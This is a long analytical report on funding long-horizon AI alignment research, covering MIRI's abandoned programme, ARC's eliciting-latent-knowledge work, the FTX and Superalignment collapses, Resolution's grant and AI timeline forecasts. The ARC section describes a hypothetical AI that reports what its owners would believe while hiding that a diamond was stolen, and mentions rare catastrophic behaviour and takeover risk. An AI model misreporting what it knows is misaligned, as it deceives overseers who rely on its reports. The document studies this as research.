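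The investor's schedule made the gift work like a five-year grant with no renewal. MIRI had expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021, so the yearly allowance covered a third or more of its costs, whatever its research produced. Few funders have come closer to the advance commitment that Manso's exploration contract requires. But the published terms limited when MIRI could spend the money and didn't tie it to a line of research.

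In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported both its research programmes at a lower level while it searched for better plans. In early 2024 it announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and they had been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger in 2023. They now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

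One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that it should hire more people to do experiments. MIRI and the Agent Foundations team parted ways later in 2024. In a forum discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said that past donations had paid for alignment publications. More recent donations had paid for research on AI governance and a book about AI's dangers.

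The gift's last and largest instalment became available after the theorists had left. Core funding protected MIRI as an institution and left it free to decide that theory was no longer the best use of its money. To protect Garrabrant's work through 2025, a donor would have had to make that a condition of the gift or give the money directly to him.

### Tolerance or concealment?

MIRI's leaders gave up their favourite idea after about four years and told their donors so. No funder forced the decision, since Open Philanthropy's two-year grant still had more than a year left, and the gifts of 2021 show that donors didn't punish it. This is much what funders hope for when they tolerate failure. Four years isn't obviously slow, because HHMI's biologists took four or five to pull ahead of their peers.

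MIRI's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether it could have stopped sooner. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its largest grant in April 2020, four months after MIRI had reported disappointing results and eight months before it announced that the research had failed. Hardly anyone outside MIRI could have known whether the research had had a bad year or reached a dead end. If MIRI had published the work, someone might have raised a fatal objection in 2018, or MIRI might have received years of comments from people who hadn't understood it.

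MIRI could have had the work checked without publishing it. During the 2016 review, it presented an unpublished result in confidence to Dewey and to Paul Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisers, and both wrote reviews. Similar yearly reviews of the new programme would have given the funder a second opinion while keeping the ideas private. No such review appears in the public notes on the 2019 and 2020 grants.

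The larger loss came after the programme ended, when MIRI said that it had failed but didn't publish the technical details. Soares could not name the cause. Anyone else who wants to replace gradient descent with something more transparent knows that a capable team gave up, but not what it tried or where it got stuck. Ruth's refuted formulation would save the next person some weeks, but MIRI's programme could save the next group very little time, even though it cost far more.

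The MIRI employee in the fundraiser discussion called a "research push of 2020/2021" absolutely the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. The push seems to have been either the end of this programme or an attempt to follow it. The employee may be right about the decision to start, since a good bet can lose, but that doesn't excuse the lack of a public record. Funders' tolerance let MIRI stop for its own reasons, but because MIRI kept the work private, others lost much of what they could have learned from it.

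### ARC and the diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, has been more open about its failed ideas. Christiano had been the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers about MIRI's work. ARC began with a problem very close to Ruth's, which it called eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to tell people what it knows.

ARC's first report, in December 2021, described an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through cameras. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the system may know that the diamond has gone while the screen still shows it. The owners could train the system to answer questions by rewarding answers that seem right to them. But a system that reports what it knows and one that predicts what the owners would believe give different answers exactly when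 the owners are wrong. They give the same answers in every case the owners can check, so this training can't distinguish between them.

ARC's researchers look for a training method that would still work in the worst case. One person proposes a method, and another tries to describe a believable, though not necessarily likely, situation in which it would fail. They then change the method until the counterexample no longer applies, or drop it if nobody can repair it. A proposal can fail in an afternoon, without an experiment or a finished paper, and the counterexample is itself a useful result.

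In early 2022 ARC invited outsiders to submit proposals for the diamond problem. It received nearly 200 and paid more than $270,000 in prizes, but none of the proposals solved the problem. ARC also published the main counterexamples. The contest came close to paying for precise failures, which seemed the most workable option for a funder who can't recognise a success. But people can disagree about whether a counterexample describes a believable situation, and a proposal may survive only because its critics haven't thought of the right counterexample.

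ARC's later work concerns heuristic arguments, which are careful estimates that fall short of proof. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, but mathematicians can estimate how common they are. They treat the two numbers as if they were prime independently of each other, then correct for the ways they aren't independent. ARC wants to make similar estimates of how a neural network will behave by reasoning from its internal structure.

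If an AI system does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of revealing it. In 2024 ARC researchers compared ways to estimate such small probabilities in very small language models. Methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the rare behaviour did better than methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity, which are closer to ARC's theory. Both kinds did better than ordinary random testing.

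ARC then narrowed its goal to estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling could with the same amount of computing. Late in 2025 Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, wrote that the group's theory had advanced faster that year than at any time since he first joined as an intern in 2022, and he gave the new goal much of the credit. Neyman is an insider, but outsiders can check progress toward this goal by comparing an estimate with a large random sample. Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment theory and experiments, said that by 2026 ARC was expanding and its work was producing open problems that specialists in complexity theory might be able to solve.

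Beating random sampling on a simple network is a long way from detecting whether a powerful AI system is lying about a diamond, and it could be another proxy problem. Unlike Ruth's sycophancy study, however, it was chosen by ARC as a step towards the original question, and failure would be evidence against the larger plan.

### Do such groups drift?

A theory group that sets its own questions, judges its own answers and hires people who think alike may drift away from the problem without noticing. One abstract result leads to another, and the work can become less relevant to safety even when the mathematics is good. MIRI was vulnerable to this by its own account. Soares wrote that it used to hire only people whose sense of what was worth studying was extremely close to its own.

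Soares replied that outside judges can do harm at an early stage. They reward what they already understand, so a researcher who tries to impress them spends her time translating new ideas into old language. He pointed to the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Soares thought a small group could work the same way and explain its work later.

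The example also supports his critics. Faraday published his experiments, and physicists who doubted his ideas could still repeat them. His results also showed him when he was wrong. MIRI's researchers could check their work with mathematical proofs and some software, but neither could show that they had chosen the right concepts for future AI systems.

MIRI announced that its main project had failed, which a group that has lost its way seldom does, so its history doesn't fit the simplest version of the drift objection. It has also changed direction several times since its founding in 2000, when it aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It is harder to say whether it noticed its mistakes soon enough. The 2016 reviewers doubted that Agent Foundations would help if deep learning prevailed, and the next year MIRI began a programme that depended on an alternative to deep learning.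 It may have had good reasons, since Soares believed that systems like today's would be too opaque to align. But theorems could not settle this disagreement, because it was about the future of AI.

In the 2025 discussion, a reader asked MIRI to list its outputs and budgets, and to say which projects it considered successes and how it could tell. The employee answered that MIRI needs freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who want a definite product should give less to MIRI. The employee rated Agent Foundations a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, and said that MIRI's estimates of its projects' chances had been quite accurate.

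A private group could let others test that last claim. MIRI could write down dated predictions about each project and leave sealed copies with its funder, to be opened when the project ends. The predictions would reveal nothing before then, and after ten projects a donor would have some idea of whether the group can judge its own work.

The funder's standards have also changed. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still includes Karnofsky's argument and his example of the two $1 million grants, but the funder now looks for clear goals and outputs that people can readily understand. If the staff aren't sure what success would look like, they don't fund the project. They also suspect that they overestimate a project's value more often than they underestimate it, which can be a reason to choose the safer grant. Ruth would struggle to meet these standards, and so might the MIRI of 2016. ARC,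 with its narrower goal, would meet them more easily. Such standards guard against drift, but they also exclude some work that must begin by finding out what success would mean.

In 2026 the founders of Resolution judged the results more harshly, writing that none of the non-profits working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier, where companies build the most capable models. They had an interest in saying so, since they were raising money for a larger organisation. Their standard also doesn't measure whether the theories are true or have helped people think more clearly, which was MIRI's aim. Still, a theory of alignment can prevent an accident only if it reaches the people who build powerful AI.

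Resolution hopes to combine some of the older ideas, including agent foundations and heuristic arguments, with current training methods. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, played an important early part in establishing today's main alignment technique, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but he did that work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

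## How secure is the money behind a long-horizon alignment group?

Resolution, the new non-profit for alignment theory and experiments, began with a grant of up to $160 million, about eleven times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI between 2016 and 2020. Its researchers are counting on years of support, but two earlier promises to AI safety researchers, one backed by a cryptocurrency fortune and the other made by OpenAI, each failed within a year.

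### A donor goes bankrupt

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with several colleagues in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. Its staff aimed to give away at least $100 million that year, and by the end of June they had made more than 260 grants and investments worth about $130 million. In November, FTX couldn't meet a rush of customer withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy. The fund's whole team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

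Grantees who were still waiting for payment had to find other money or stop their work. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for replacement grants, which helped successful applicants but left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Grantees that had already received money from FTX risked having to return it after the company went bankrupt. US bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company try to recover gifts it made in the two years before it failed, even from charities that knew nothing of any fraud. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's new managers also went to court to get records of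 $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety.

Payment in advance protects researchers if a funder loses interest, but not if the funder's money turns out to belong to someone else. Suppose a group received a two-year grant of $600,000 in full and had spent half of it on salaries when the donor went bankrupt. The group would have to set aside the remaining $300,000, and it might also owe the $300,000 it had already spent.

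### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that point. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received anything close to a fifth.

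OpenAI promised only a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, so even if it had kept the promise, that amount would have become a smaller share of its total as the total grew. If the total had tripled every year (an invented rate), the promised amount would have been less than 1% of it by the fourth year.

OpenAI ended Superalignment's four-year plan after ten months. Superalignment was a department of OpenAI itself, so it had no outside body to appeal to, and people outside the company couldn't see whether the promised computing power had arrived. A grantee who doesn't get paid, by contrast, can show a signed agreement and a bank statement. Superalignment's researchers were at least in demand, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month, whereas many people with unpaid FTX grants had no employer.

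### What Resolution can count on

Resolution, originally called Sequent, brings together Timaeus, a small non-profit, and members of the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. Timaeus studies how neural networks change as they learn, using singular learning theory, the mathematics of models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work there.

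Resolution describes its grant from Coefficient Giving as $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. The grant has no published end date, so researchers thinking of joining Resolution have to estimate how long the money will last from its costs.

The table uses a cost of $500,000 a year per employee, including overheads. That figure is a guess for an organisation that pays well above academic rates, and the computing budgets are also invented. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

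| Staff | Computing, per year | Total, per year | $108 million lasts | $160 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $10 million | $30 million | 3.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 40 | $40 million | $60 million | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 80 | $10 million | $50 million | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 80 | $40 million | $80 million | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

Resolution's money would last longer than this, because the organisation will take time to reach full size. But on these assumptions, an organisation that grew to 80 people with heavy computing needs and received the whole grant would run out of money sooner than one that stayed at 40, spent little on computing and never qualified for the extra funding. A cautious researcher might prefer the smaller version, even though the funder would consider the larger one the success.

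Neither condition depends on what the research finds. A team could refute its own central idea in the first year without Resolution losing any of the $52 million. The founders say they would also value evidence that alignment is hard. MIRI's core funding didn't depend on its findings either, but Resolution's comes with a clear statement that failure is possible.

A group with funding can still have trouble hiring. The Future of Humanity Institute never received all of its 2018 gift, partly because the university froze its hiring. Resolution controls its own recruitment, so it doesn't face that risk. But its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting people other groups need. It also won't match the shares AI companies offer.

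The pressure to show results returns with the next round of fundraising. Resolution's founders want to raise much more money from several sources once they have demonstrated success with partly automated research. In its launch post, the group planned to raise $100–150 million first and then at least ten times as much. Few donors could give a billion dollars or more, and those who could would probably want to see successes first. If the existing money lasts three years and raising more takes one, the teams have about two years to produce those successes.

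Resolution also depends on companies it may criticise. It needs a lot of computing power and access to the most capable AI models, and its founders warn that AI companies may not share those models with outside groups that lack strong security. A company could therefore slow Resolution's work by withholding its models, even if Resolution's grant continued.

### Bets that could all fail

Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", chosen so that any one success would give people more reason to trust an AI system before it is built. The founders list five areas they find promising and expect to start with some of them.

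- Scalable oversight studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which is Ruth's checking problem.
- Learning theory covers Timaeus's mathematics and other theories of how networks learn.
- Heuristic arguments are the careful estimates that the Alignment Research Center works on.
- Game theory includes MIRI's old subject, agent foundations.
- Work on personas looks for simple patterns behind the different ways a model can behave.

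Suppose there are five bets, each with a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. But all five may rely on AI systems doing useful research soon enough. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and each bet has a 40% chance of success if it happens and none otherwise. Each bet still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46%. Another bet that relies on the same automation would help less than one that could succeed without it.

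The founders think progress on one bet can also help another. Learning theory might show when during training a model's behaviour is easiest to change, but not what that behaviour should be, which scalable oversight might show. Resolution wants its researchers in the same building because groups in different organisations that shared ideas only every six months would have few chances to discover such combinations.

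Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors, who will report to Irving, substantial autonomy over their direction, hiring and team culture, so that its research bets stay different. The founders believe that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and they worry that the same could happen at Resolution. The arrangement gives researchers some protection from each other's tastes, which MIRI lacked when it hired people who thought alike.

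If a director's bet fails, Resolution could close that division and offer its researchers places in another, which a group with a single idea can't do. But neither of its announcements explains how Irving would decide to end a bet, and the directors would be judging their own work in the meantime. Resolution could settle this by appointing outside reviewers and setting a review date for each bet before anyone has a job to defend. Ruth might fit well in the scalable oversight division if she has enough experience, since Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring.

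### Five funders instead of one

FAR.AI, the safety organisation that Adam Gleave runs, raised its money from more sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal funders for the commitments FAR.AI won in 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It argues that having several funders lets it offer long-term posts and keep working when funding conditions change.

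Suppose every funder has an 80% chance of renewing. A group with one funder has a 20% chance of losing all its funding. A group with five equal and independent funders has a 94% chance of keeping at least three of them, but only a 33% chance of keeping all five. Diversifying makes closure very unlikely but some loss of income likely, so the group needs reserves to keep its promises to staff. Having more funders also takes more administration. A group with five staggered two-year grants has a renewal roughly every five months, while Resolution took six weeks to get from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant.

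FAR.AI's five funders are also not fully independent of each other or of AI companies. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for most of CSET's launch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and an industry body formed by the leading AI companies supports the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI hasn't published how much each funder gave. If Coefficient Giving provided most of the money, losing it would matter far more than losing the other four combined.

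The Alignment Project has still more backers, including governments, charities, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60, about one in thirteen applicants. The awards totaled £27 million, an average of £450,000 each.

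OpenAI provided $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the fund, without any say in which projects won. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders should explore ideas that would matter even if today's main methods stop working. That describes long-horizon research well, but the grants are too short for much of it.

| | Resolution | FAR.AI | A project in the Alignment Project |
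|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Over $30 million in commitments during 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Source | One funder | Five principal funders | Many backers, through UK AISI |
| Length | No public end date | Depends on each funder | 6 to 24 months recommended |
| Condition for further payments | Hiring and computing needs, for the last $52 million | Depends on each funder | Milestone reports |
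| What comes next | A much larger fundraising round | Renewals, one funder at a time | A new application, probably elsewhere |

Having many backers doesn't help a researcher much when all the backers' money passes through one programme. Ministers had announced a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but by August it looked unlikely, and UK AISI gave no reason. Several of the people who had run the project were by then founding Resolution, which may be part of the reason. Any grantee whose research sponsor was among them also lost the person in the funder's office who best understood why she had no results in month seven.

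### How few donors there are

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Resolution's firm funding alone is nine times that. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate how its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, so the same donor funds the theorists, the investigators and some of the journalists who cover them.

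Coefficient Giving is much less likely than FTX to collapse, since it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but a solvent donor can still change its priorities. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, withdrew from several fields that Open Philanthropy had supported, including wild animal welfare. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a non-profit in that field, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, according to KSL.

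Alignment groups have had little opportunity to diversify their funding. If only one donor will pay for theory on a large scale, a group must either rely on that donor or stay small. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organisation might grow a lot, but that he didn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. For that to be true of alignment theory, other large donors would have to appear, and most of the likely ones own shares in AI companies.

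### Donations that follow the share price

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money that could follow. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares, and Anthropic matches each one with up to three of its own. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings.

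The price fell below $83 within two weeks, then rose to about $120, 45% above $83, by 3 December, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The table applies both prices to the estimates Canelakes reports.

| Source | At $83 | At $120 | Earliest giving | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $102 billion | No timetable yet | Anthropic has contributed the shares, but it owns the fund |
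| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | $96 billion | Spring 2027 for most shares | An estimate of what employees have pledged |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $162 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Revocable and not legally binding |

The value of the Public Benefit Fund alone changed by $32 billion between the two prices, four times what Coefficient Giving has directed in its history. Even the employees' money may arrive slowly, because many will give through donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends grants), and the law sets no deadline for paying that money out.

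Nobody has said how much of this will go to alignment research. If the Public Benefit Fund and the employees together spent 1% of their money on it over ten years, it would receive about $136 million a year at the $83 price, more than ten times Open Philanthropy's 2024 figure. They might also spend nothing on it. Anthropic's announced gifts so far include $50 million for non-profits around San Francisco and $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs.

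OpenAI's listing is less certain. Resolution's founders hope for money from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of the company. OpenAI filed for a listing in June and hoped to complete it in 2026, but has postponed it to the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). By early December it was struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors, after seeking $30 billion in September, and its revenue was below its targets. In September, Berger projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming that both companies would list.

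Suppose a donor pledges 100,000 Anthropic shares to an alignment group. They were worth $8.8 million on 23 November and about $12 million ten days later. If the group plans its hiring around the higher price and the shares fall back to the lower one before they arrive, it loses more than a quarter of its budget. The group can't sell the shares until it receives them, so it bears the risk of a fall until then. A donor who wants to protect long-term research could instead pledge a fixed sum in dollars and bear that risk herself.

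Having several funders would help less if most of them depend on AI shares, because a fall in those shares would hit them all at once. Some donors may accept this risk, reasoning that AI shares rise most when AI is advancing quickly and alignment research is most urgent. But a theorist in the third year of a five-year project still needs her salary when AI shares fall.

Donors' shares in AI companies could also affect what a group feels free to publish. Resolution's founders stayed outside the companies partly because, if they find only obstacles, "it is easier to be loud from the outside". If their next billion dollars comes from shareholders in those companies, a loud enough warning could reduce their funding.

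## Is long-horizon research worth sheltering if powerful AI may be near?

A donor can protect a five-year project from a fall in AI shares by pledging a fixed sum, but the pledge can't protect it from powerful AI arriving in year three. Critics of long-horizon research argue that alignment work that takes ten years to produce results is wasted if companies build the decisive systems in three. Someone might deploy a dangerous system before researchers know how to make it safe, or AI systems might become able to finish the research themselves in a few weeks.

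### What a long horizon costs

If AI has the same 10% chance each year of making a project obsolete, a three-year project has a 73% chance of still mattering when it ends (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a ten-year project has a 35% chance. The ten-year project is the better choice only if its result would be worth more than about twice as much.

| Yearly chance that AI overtakes the work | Three-year project still matters | Ten-year project still matters | How much more the ten-year result must be worth |
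|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 2.1 times |
| 25% | 42% | 6% | 7.5 times |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 128 times |

A researcher on short projects can also finish several of them in the time a long one takes. Suppose Ruth could either publish one modest safety paper a year or solve the checking problem at the end of year three. With no risk from AI, the solution would have to be worth three papers. With a 10% yearly risk it would have to be worth 3.3, and with a 25% yearly risk, 4.1. The solution to a ten-year problem would have to be worth ten papers with no risk, 17 at the lower rate and 50 at the higher one. So the objection only slightly weakens the case for a question like Ruth's, but it greatly weakens the case for a ten-year programme if the yearly chance is high.

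### How near is powerful AI?

The fastest forecasts of AI progress became much faster in November 2026. On 5 November, the testing group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI.

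Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster.

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A superhuman AI researcher here means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had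 reported that its authors' timelines had hardly changed. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The later update names METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change, so its forecast rests heavily on evidence that few people have seen.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who also expects rapid progress, thinks they have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in AI safety still expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

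Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. He uses data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. AI models completed 80% of tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted tasks 33 and 41 times as long. This is good evidence that AI can't yet do a long research project alone, but weaker evidence against METR's finding, because a laboratory can speed up a lot by handing thousands of short tasks to AI.

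The philosopher Toby Ord, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, gives a much wider range. In March 2026, *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gave a median date of 2038 for AI that was doubling the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if misaligned. Ord gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between three and 100 years from the time of writing. In an interview recorded on 2 July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought it was probably a decade away. Both estimates came before METR's report.

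The table uses three of these views to estimate the chance that a project started in early 2026 would finish in time. Ord's ten-year figure is interpolated, and the second row assumes a constant yearly chance.

| Forecast | Milestone | Three-year project | Ten-year project | How much more the ten-year result must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that transforms the world | 90% | About 57% | 1.6 times |
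| A commenter on Ord's essay, who gave even odds within five years | Full automation of AI research | 66% | 25% | 2.6 times |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, as Ord reports it | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | 72% | 24% (nearly 11 years) | 3 times |

Even Kokotajlo, whom Ord calls a leading figure in the short-timelines camp, gave a very long project a one in four chance of finishing in time. His November forecast is much less favorable to such projects. If a superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027, a three-year project starting now has less than an even chance of finishing in time.

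A funder who doesn't know which forecasters to believe should average each project's chances of finishing before powerful AI arrives, rather than averaging the yearly rates. Suppose it thinks the yearly chance of arrival is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. Averaging the chances of finishing gives 49% for a three-year project and 30% for a ten-year one, so the ten-year result needs to be worth 1.6 times as much as the three-year one. At the average yearly rate of 27.5%, it would need to be worth more than nine times as much. If the fast forecasters are right, neither project is likely to finish in time, so the choice matters mainly if the slow forecasters are right. A one-year project keeps more of its advantage, with a 73% chance of finishing.

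### Spreading the bets

Ord draws a similar conclusion for people planning their own work. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one in five chance transformative AI comes first, so the project keeps 80% of its value. If someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be the best about half the time after considering them. He thinks people already working on AI risk lean heavily towards early arrival and probably underrate slower work, such as basic research and new organisations.

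The commenter in the table replied that most people should still focus on short timelines, because early arrival is more dangerous, fewer people have prepared for it, and it is easier to plan for, since the world would resemble today's. The commenter also believes that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives early.

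A rough research note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, recommends that experienced researchers who can start immediately focus on scenarios where powerful AI arrives early, because these researchers have the best chance of reducing the risk in time. It recommends that funders concerned with AI takeover plan for scenarios nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a hurry. The note also estimates that preventing a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if powerful AI arrived in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It acknowledges that these figures are two people's guesses.

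This advice creates a problem for anyone trying to shelter long-term research. Funders have reason to pay for long projects, but judging by HHMI's investigators, the researchers who would make the best use of a long, forgiving grant already have strong records, and the note advises those researchers to work on urgent problems. A funder could instead shelter newer researchers, although the evidence that long grants help them is thinner.

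### What an unfinished project leaves behind

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that an unfinished project can still be useful, whereas the arithmetic so far counts it as worthless. He expects AI systems to take over alignment research at some point, and says people will direct them better in areas that people already partly understand. Even a theory decades from practical use could then serve as instructions for an AI doing the research. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, because research on current language models is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

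Charbel-Raphaël, who commented on Nesov's post, accepts that half a paper is better than none but thinks short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He argues that deep theory takes time away from policy work and the safety of existing systems, and that a mistaken theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI researchers that inherit it. He also suspects that theorists like Nesov's argument partly because it lets them continue their work.

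His own discount still changes the result. If an overtaken project keeps a tenth of its value and the yearly chance of being overtaken is 25%, the expected value of the ten-year project rises from 6% to 15% of its full value, and that of the three-year project from 42% to 48%. To match the three-year project's expected value, the ten-year result then has to be worth about three times as much as the three-year result, instead of seven and a half times.

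Someone must also choose to give the unfinished theory to the AI agents doing the research. Nikola Jurkovic argued in the same discussion that AI companies' agents will ignore any research that the companies' leaders don't respect, so theorists should work on their credibility now. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that outsiders could buy access to nearly the best models and do the work themselves. Thane Ruthenis doubted that this access would last, because companies might stop selling their strongest models, and during rapid progress a 90-day delay could leave a huge gap in ability between the companies' models and those available to outsiders.

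Since then, the evidence has shifted in favour of Jurkovic and Ruthenis. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's acceleration comes from models it hasn't released. A sheltered theorist therefore needs either a good relationship with a company or a funder who can get her access to such models. She also needs to write down her work as she goes. ARC's published counterexamples are available to any AI researcher, while MIRI's private programme left almost nothing to hand over.

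### Buying more time

Lifland and colleagues assumed in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but they want companies to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Ord thinks a US-China treaty on superintelligence is possible. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that by late November OpenAI had published figures on its progress in the early stage of training and proposed them as a measure of pace.

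Even a small chance of an agreement to slow AI would matter a lot to long projects. Suppose the yearly chance that AI overtakes the work is 25%, but there is a 20% chance of an agreement that cuts it to 5% from the start. The possible agreement roughly triples a ten-year project's chance of finishing in time, from 6% to 16%, but raises a three-year project's only from 42% to 51%. Almost three-quarters of the ten-year project's chance comes from the agreement. A pause would also be less useful if nobody had begun the slow research it was meant to make time for, because a field can't train theorists in the month after a treaty.

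### Work that nobody else will do

Resolution's founders think safety research at AI companies is too narrow. They say researchers who join a company to try something different tend to get drawn into urgent work on the systems that come before superintelligence. If they are right, an extra theorist outside the companies adds more than an extra experimenter inside them, and that advantage can outweigh the longer wait for results.

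The short post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* makes the argument in its starkest form. If no quick approach can work, a long project is the better choice however soon AI arrives, because a short one would achieve nothing. The post's author doesn't hold that premise, and a reader replied that nobody could be confident of it when people had tried so few approaches. But a weaker premise is enough. With a 25% chance each year that powerful AI arrives, a ten-year project is a better choice than a three-year one if it is eight times as likely to solve the problem. Funders would learn more by asking applicants to defend an estimate of that ratio than by asking them when powerful AI will arrive.

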